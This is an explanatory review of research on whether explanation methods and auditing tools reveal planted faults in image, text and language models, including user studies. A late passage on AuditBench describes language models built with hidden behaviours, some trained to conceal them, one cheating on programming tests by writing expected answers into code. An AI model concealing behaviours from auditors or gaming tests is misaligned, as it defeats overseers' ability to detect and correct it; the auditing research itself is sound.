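To find out how often explanations miss a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can make such a model by altering the training data, for example by adding a hospital tag to every X-ray of one class. Before computing explanations, they check that the trained model relies on the tag, because a model may not use every cue in its training data. They then see whether the explanations reveal the tag. They also run the same methods on a normal model, since a method that highlights the tag in both models can't identify the faulty one.

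Adebayo, whose thesis questioned whether explanations work as debugging tools, ran the best-known experiments of this kind with several colleagues.

### How gradients and concept vectors explain a prediction

Most of the attribution methods in these experiments start from a gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. The simplest map, the input gradient, shows the size of this number for every pixel. These maps are often speckled, so SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their maps.

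A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a pixel that matters a lot. Integrated gradients addresses this by following the image as it changes gradually from a baseline, often plain black, into the actual picture:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the picture, b is the baseline, F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the picture). Suppose the output equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0, so the pixel seems irrelevant. Between 0 and 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives a score of 1, the pixel's full contribution. A black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the model relies on it. Expected Gradients, the method DeGrave and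 colleagues applied to COVID-19 detectors, averages over many baselines instead.

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is computed. Many units in a network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The usual gradient calculation works backwards from the output, sending a signal through every unit that passed on a positive value. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals on the way back, so mainly evidence in favour of the class remains.

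Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) asks about a property that people can name instead of about pixels:

1. Collect pictures that have the property, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and pictures that don't.
2. Record the network's activations in one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights are the concept vector.
3. For each picture of the class in question, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. Multiply it by the concept vector, number by number, and add up the products. A positive sum means that a step towards the concept would raise the class score.
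4. The TCAV score is the share of these pictures with a positive sum.

With only two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, which is positive, so the tag counts in favour of the class. The method can test any concept, but only if someone has thought of it and collected examples.

### Four faults and fifteen attribution methods

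Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, in the model's parameters or in the inputs the model receives after training. They planted four faults and examined the maps from 15 methods, but did not test every method on every fault.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the maps looked like |
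|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost parameters | Reset a trained network's layers to random values, starting from the top | Those of several methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else | Often similar to those of a network trained on clothing |

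When shown only backgrounds, with no bird or dog, the network trained on the altered backgrounds still predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the network's explanation maps with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

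All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a more lenient standard. That standard weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so a method can score well partly because its output is being compared with its own output. One method scored 0.98 on the lenient standard and 0.075 on the strict one. Most of the methods did reveal the background, but less clearly than the lenient scores suggest.

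Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers compared maps of the same training picture from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned a wrong label. The similarity between the maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A likely reason is that a map shows which pixels mattered, and a network may use the same parts of a dog whether it has learned to call the picture "dog" or "bird".

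Resetting a network's higher layers destroys its ability to turn visual features into a decision, so a faithful map should change a lot. Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods stayed almost the same. One of these methods was a variant of LRP, the family that exposed the copyright tags on horse photographs. Such maps can look convincing while showing little about why the model chose its answer.

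Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already reported that some attribution methods depend neither on the model nor on the data it learned from. Yona (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of tasks confounds those experiments, so they don't fully establish the conclusion. That objection doesn't apply to a mathematical proof by Sixt and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, which supports the finding for guided backpropagation and related methods.

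The clothing pictures show that judging maps by eye can be misleading. Input-gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to maps from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between the two networks' pixel orderings was only about 0.001. The maps probably looked alike because both showed the outline of the garment.

### Cues that nobody has thought of

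The researchers in the 2020 experiments knew which background to look for, but an engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore tested known and unknown cues separately in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022).

The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five age classes, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each task, the training pictures of one class contained an added cue, which was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty.

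To confirm that a model relied on the cue, the researchers defined a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the affected class. If the model switches 90 of 100 hand X-rays to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

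They then compared attribution maps in four ways, again using structural similarity:

- **Known cue:** the faulty model's map of a tagged picture against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the faulty model's map of an untagged picture against the normal model's map of the same picture. A high value means that nothing in the map would warn the user.
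- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged picture against the faulty model's map of it. A high value means that a user might suspect a model that has no fault.
- **False alarm against the ideal:** the normal model's map of a tagged picture against the map that highlights only the tag. A high value is again bad.

The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
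|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, so all four methods highlighted a known tag at least moderately well. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. In the dog task, the normal model's input-gradient map matched the tag-only map with a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the model that did use the tag. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, which is why the edits in the horse and COVID-19 cases mattered so much.

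Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown tag. Their figures support this best for guided backpropagation, where the two models' maps were quite similar in all three tasks (0.64 to 0.75). For the other methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the fault may have changed the maps noticeably, but this is hard to judge without knowing how much two normal models' maps differ. Even a noticeable change would be little help to an engineer who has only the faulty model and no normal one to compare it with.

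The attribution methods failed to reveal the background blur even when the researchers knew about it. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. Blur has no distinct object for a map to highlight, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show which property of the background the model is using.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it did not reliably detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty model's scores did not differ significantly from the normal model's. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps did. The researchers also tried ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur. Ranking the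 training examples that most influenced a prediction had a limitation similar to TCAV's, because the user needed to start from a test picture with the cue.

### Would people reject the faulty model?

Both papers also tested whether people could use the explanations. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. They saw pictures, the model's answers and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

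The median rating for a normal model was 4 with input gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model with a spurious background, it was 2 with input gradients or SmoothGrad and still 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps for this model did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dogs, which many people can recognise. Someone who can't read an X-ray could not check the answers this way.

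The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
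| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people using TCAV conclusively rejected the faulty model, and only after a warning. The explanations helped somewhat even without a warning, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training examples gave the normal model a 3 as well. A team with these ratings might well have released the faulty model.

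### Information that people can't see

Even when people fail to find the fault, the explanations may still contain traces of it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple pictures. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then had to identify which of the remaining models were faulty. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

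The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. On pictures of the affected class that did not contain the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time with attribution maps. So the maps carried information about the cue even when it was absent from the picture, although Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't perceive this information. The result also depends on having many models already labelled as faulty or normal, which an engineer checking a single new model doesn't have.

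The same paper criticises the similarity measures from the 2022 study. In a toy task, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, nearly as high as the 1 scored by perfect maps. The classifier's accuracy differed much more, at 51% for the noise maps and 82% for the perfect ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images have almost no similarity, so the measure probably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled. This makes the small differences in their table less reliable but doesn't affect the ratings people gave.

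Some maps contain a visible trace of the planted fault. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of cats and cars in which every car had a small white square in the top left corner. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of an ordinary gradient map was inside it 96% of the time. For Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from a late layer of the network, it was inside the square 100% of the time. On pictures without the square, the brightest point was still in that empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. Many people would be suspicious of a map that peaks on an empty corner, even if they had never seen the square.

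But a square that never moves is an easy case. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that shortcuts often change position between pictures. Its method adds up attribution scores over recognisable regions across many pictures. It detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures, including some that hardly affected accuracy. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the shortcut was a patch on pictures of sheep. Maps of a test picture without the patch could not reveal the patch, but the training pictures that most influenced the prediction were sheep with the patch.

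### Explanations can be worse for some groups

LIME and several other methods explain a model by fitting a simpler one to it. Researchers judge the simpler model by its fidelity, or how closely its predictions match the original's, and usually report the average over all cases. This average can hide poor explanations for a particular group, just as average accuracy can hide poor predictions.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) calculated fidelity separately by sex or race in four datasets. The largest gap came from LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Of five racial groups, the one with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average, although overall fidelity was above 85% in every experiment.

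Other gaps were much smaller. With LIME and a neural network, the gap from the average was 6.9 points for predictions of income and less than 1 point for predictions of death in intensive care and of reoffending. SHAP, another widely used attribution method, had no gap when it could use every feature, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few features, which people often do to keep explanations readable. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

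These gaps can hide a fault that an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women for a loan, while a simple stand-in for it approves 60% of men and 55% of women. The difference between men and women then appears to be 5 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap in approval rates changes by exactly the difference between the stand-in's average errors for the two groups.

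Two attempts to make the explanations fairer had mixed results. Giving extra weight to cases that a first version of LIME got wrong narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting a decision tree mostly didn't help, and in one case it widened the gap substantially. For anyone using explanations to debug a model, the lesson is to check fidelity in each group that matters.

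### Proposing cues and testing them

The methods in Adebayo's experiments date from about 2010 to 2018 and require the user to notice a pattern across many pictures. *RoentMod* (2025) instead tests for shortcuts by editing chest X-rays. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes replacing image-by-image inspection with an automated, quantitative audit. Other recent systems list possible cues in words, so the user doesn't have to think of them first.

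In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted faults in audio classifiers by training them on recordings in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Their system silences short segments of a recording to find those that matter most to the prediction. Six audio models describe these segments in words, and a language model summarises the descriptions for each class. The system keeps a concept only if at least three of the six audio models support it.

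The researchers planted five cues and checked whether each classifier relied on its cue by testing it on recordings with and without the cue. Four classifiers did. The system clearly named three of their cues: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. It described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to associate dogs with clocks, and the system's list for it did not include clocks. The lists contained mistakes, such as "sneezing" for a dog's high-pitched sounds, so a person still had to check them against the recordings. Five cues are too few to estimate how often the system would miss one.

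Ravuru and Srivastava developed a system for text that also tests whether each proposed cue affects the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe the process:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. One pattern might be "the second sentence contains a negation".
2. The system runs every program on the data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
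3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier doesn't choose that label unusually often, the system drops the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the rewrite. The system confirms a cue if the rewriting significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

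On MNLI, the sentence-pair task in which "never" suggests a contradiction, ten patterns passed the statistical checks. The last step confirmed that two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), relied on nine and six of them, respectively. One pattern combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, but neither model relied on it.

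As a control, the researchers applied the system to film reviews, where words such as "terrible" legitimately indicate a negative opinion. Thirteen patterns had enough examples for the final test, which confirmed none of them. This suggests that the test can tell spurious cues from words that express what the model should detect, although the researchers ran it with only one model and one random seed.

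The confirmed patterns also helped repair the models. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share many words, though one sentence often doesn't follow from the other. BERT's accuracy on it rose by 12.58 points, from about 52% to 65%, and RoBERTa's by about 4 points. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with the same repair method and hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for telltale single words, followed by the same statistical checks, achieved most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 68.2%.

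Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their system can find only patterns that fit into a short program, which excludes cues such as writing style or topic. A rewrite can also change more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. The language model that proposes patterns may have been trained on text describing MNLI's well-known shortcuts, so rediscovering them is weaker evidence than finding a shortcut nobody had described.

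### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Researchers usually plant cues that are easy to add, easy for the model to learn and easy to recognise in an explanation. Natural faults may be subtler or come from several weak cues together. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from tests with planted cues might not transfer to real-world settings. An obvious tag may make a method look better than it is, while an artificial blur may make it look worse because the blur may be harder to detect than most natural cues.

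*AuditBench* (2026) introduces 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. The agent succeeded more often when a model had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents than when it had learned from demonstrations, which suggests that the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily it can be found. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

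*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched models' responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

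The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a system that describes activations in words, or one that answers questions about them. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but here none improved the predictions. This was true for both models under study and for predicting agents from three companies.

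The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but seldom connected them. In cases where the edit worked, the output of the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, but the tasks also differed. In the earlier tests, agents had to uncover a hidden behaviour, while in this one they had to predict the effect of an edit to a conversation they could already read. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

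## Studies of people who use explanations to find errors

An explanation helps with debugging only if the person reading it notices the fault and acts on it. In the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations made people less keen on a faulty model, but often not enough for them to reject it. Other researchers have asked organisations how they use explanations, or watched people use them to look for errors.

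### Who uses explanations at work

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Most of them struggled to debug models that performed poorly, and wanted to know why a model failed on certain inputs. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. The main users were engineers and data scientists, who mostly used explanations to check a model before release. The people affected by a model's decisions seldom saw the explanations.

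The most common technique was to score each input feature's importance, usually with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of a high income given no information about a person, 30% given only their age, 40% given only their education, and 60% given both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15. Education adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the 40-point rise. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the values.

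One company used heatmaps, a kind of attribution map, to check models that read drivers' facial expressions from video. The heatmaps showed that its detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers could not check 100 million video frames this way. Each heatmap describes one frame, and averaging them is meaningless because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. An insurer used influence functions to find the past drivers who most affected each customer's predicted risk. Many of these drivers were outliers who affected everyone's prediction, so the results were useless as explanations for individual customers.

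These interviews show that people do use explanations to debug models, but not how often this works. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may not be typical.

### Data scientists with standard tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use popular interpretability tools to find ordinary problems. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what tends to go wrong in their work, then built those problems into a task using US census data on income. They gave eleven other data scientists the data, a trained model and an interpretability tool. Six had a GAM, the readable kind of model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and five had SHAP explanations of an opaque model. The researchers asked a question about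 each problem and counted the response as a success if the participant expressed confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 of 11 |
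| Redundant features | Included education twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

These counts give an average of 2.6 problems per person (the paper gives 2.5). Even this average is too favorable to the tools, because the last two questions nearly give away the answer. Participants noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible 44. They were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

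The false ages made predicted income jump at exactly 38. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another found that averages in the data agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the data contained the same false ages the model had learned from, so this agreement was not evidence that the pattern was real.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it as unready for use. Overall, only 18% rated the model's readiness low, and 14% were neutral. At most 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any type of chart meant, and about half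 did not understand them at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did. Neither part of the study had a group working without a tool, so the study shows that people miss many problems when they have these tools, but not whether they would find more without them.

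### Does seeing the formula help?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. The workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but some workers also saw the model's formula.

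The simplest formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million, and the model's price was far too high. In the first two experiments, workers who could see this formula corrected the price less than workers who saw only the prediction. The formula did make the model easier to understand, since workers who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but being able to predict a model's output is evidently not enough to recognise when that output is wrong.

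In the third experiment, workers priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, workers did not price the apartments first, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula returned. Some workers in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These workers corrected the price more, and the formula made no significant difference among them.

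The researchers suggest that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The warning's effect is consistent with this, although the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which contains little information. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people correct more errors when something directs their attention to the unusual case.

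For ordinary apartments, workers with a model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The researchers used the formula themselves when they noticed that it added a large amount per bathroom and chose apartments that the model would overprice as a result. Reading a formula to find cases where it will fail is closer to what an engineer does than estimating a series of prices.

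### Heatmaps compared with similar pictures

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier's answer was correct. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class, as measured by the network. One type of map came from a separate program that highlights the main object in any picture without using the classifier.

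| Extra information | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The classifier got a third of the pictures right. Another third were ordinary pictures it got wrong, and the rest contained small changes designed to fool it. Someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%, better than any of the groups judging dogs. Similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, which includes many everyday objects. On dog breeds, similar pictures lowered scores, as did one of the maps. Most people can't distinguish closely related breeds, so three pictures of a nearly identical dog can make a wrong label look right.

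Heatmaps look more helpful when the researchers reweight the results to match the usual mix of unaltered ImageNet pictures. A simple rule that accepts an answer if the classifier is confident enough would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. But even people whose heatmap did not depend on the classifier beat the simple rule by about six points or more. Some of the benefit may therefore come from pointing out the main object rather than from showing how the classifier works.

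The researchers also tested 11 machine learning specialists. The six who saw similar pictures averaged 76.7%, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. This suggests that expertise doesn't reverse the result, but the groups are very small. The task also differs from debugging, because an engineer with labelled test data already knows which answers are wrong and wants to know why.

Nguyen and colleagues found that three standard automatic scores for heatmaps, which measure whether a map covers the right object, barely predicted people's accuracy. The highest correlation was 0.22. A new heatmap method can therefore score well without helping people find errors.

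### Engineers who examined groups of failures

The most favourable study is by Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. It introduced Barlow, one of the slice-finding methods in the SpotCheck comparison. Barlow works as follows:

1. Run the pictures through a second network that was trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, and record its features. Such features tend to be easier for people to recognise.
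2. For one class, choose the 20 features that reveal most about whether the model under examination will make a mistake.
3. Use them to fit a small decision tree, which splits the pictures into clusters with higher and lower error rates.
4. For each split, show the pictures in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it appears, and altered copies that exaggerate it.

In one standard network, Barlow found a feature that responds to buckles on purses. The network misclassified 42% of the purses in which this feature was weak and about 21% of the others. An engineer could then collect more pictures of purses without buckles.

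Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow for an hour to examine two groups of pictures. All of them could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. They noticed several surprising cues, such as a feature for recognising seat belts that seemed to respond to hair. They also suggested fixes, most often collecting more data.

These sessions show that engineers can look at a display of failures and come up with a plausible cause and a plan to fix it. Nobody carried out the repairs, so it is unknown whether the causes were right or the plans would have worked. The sessions also had no comparison group, and the researchers had chosen the first group of pictures because its features were easy to describe. Participants could not know what Barlow had missed, and it found only 43% of the planted weak spots in SpotCheck.

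### When users succeed

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate what made users succeed, but four conditions recur.

People do better when they already have a suspicion to check. One of the data scientists observed by Kaur and colleagues said it was hard to judge a tool's output without a hypothesis. This condition has the best experimental support, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly chose which participants to warn. It also limits what explanations can do, since somebody must already know roughly where the problem lies to give a warning.

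Users also need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer or an irrelevant cue. Microsoft's engineers could see without special training that hair shouldn't identify a seat belt, but most of the people judging dog breeds lacked comparable knowledge of dogs.

The third condition is that people see many failures together. A single heatmap may show that a model used a collar, but a cluster of failures can show that the model fails more often when the collar is missing. Most of the data scientists who had explanations for only 20 misclassified people recognised that these were too few to suggest improvements.

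Finally, users need a way to test their suspicions by changing the input and running the model again. The participant who thought the jump at 38 made sense had no such test, and so had no reason to reconsider. Barlow reports only correlations, and Singla and colleagues list tests with altered data as future work.

The evidence on all four points is fairly old and indirect. The larger experiments used members of the public instead of engineers, and the sessions were short, while real debugging can take weeks and involve colleagues who know the data. All five studies predate 2025 and concern models for images or tables, though a few interviewees worked with text. Recent studies of people are scarce. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes one of only six sessions, in which computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in image models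 that make predictions from recognisable concepts.

### AI agents as users

Much of the newer work gives the tools to AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times. *AuditBench*, the set of language models with planted behaviours, measured how often an agent identified the behaviour within ten guesses. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue, and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

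The five tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to reveal their behaviour. One tool, which pushed models towards honesty, often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

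The agent also had trouble turning clues into hypotheses. Through conversation alone, it discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

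In an earlier exercise that *AuditBench* cites, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. The agent in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Stronger agents may make better use of the tools, although the much stronger ones that Karvonen and colleagues tested gained nothing overall from tools that read activations. Those tools improved some of the agents' predictions and made others worse. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that current tools of this kind bring agents no clear gains, but it relies on the same study.

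Testing a suspicion about a language model is often easier than predicting the result. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent trace odd behaviour by editing prompts, a full investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

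## Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

Editing a prompt can reveal what triggers an odd behaviour in a language model, but not how the model learned it. To keep the behaviour out of the next version, developers need to find the training examples responsible.

Each picture in an image classifier's training data usually has one label, and most faults show up as wrong labels. A language model's answer, however, can be accurate, too long, flattering and full of bold text all at once, and developers may want to keep some of these properties and remove others.

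The way companies train language models makes the causes of their behaviour harder to separate. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then goes through post-training, which shapes its behaviour as an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. The next stage often uses a preference dataset, a collection of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better without a stated reason. If the preferred responses tend to contain more emojis, the model learns to use more emojis, much as ChatGPT learned to mention goblins from a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style.

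These datasets are too large to check by reading. Dolci, a public preference dataset from the research institute Ai2, has about 260,000 pairs. If a harmful pattern appears in 0.1% of them, someone who reads 300 random pairs has about a one-in-four chance of seeing it.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

The most direct way to test whether an example matters is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every pair in Dolci would take 260,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, instead estimate the result from the finished model:

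change in test loss if example z is left out ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, a list showing how that loss would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly.
- ∇L(test) is the same list for the test example.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the fact that parameters move further where the loss surface is flatter.

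A positive result means that the training example was helping with the test example, and a negative one means that it was doing harm.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, which it outputs as its prediction for every number. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. The 100 training numbers average 4, so the model predicts 4. On a test number of 3, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. One of the training numbers is 10, with a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6. The formula estimates that leaving it out will change the test loss by 1/100 × 1 × (−6) = −0.06. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 3.94 and changes the test loss by −0.059, very close to the estimate.

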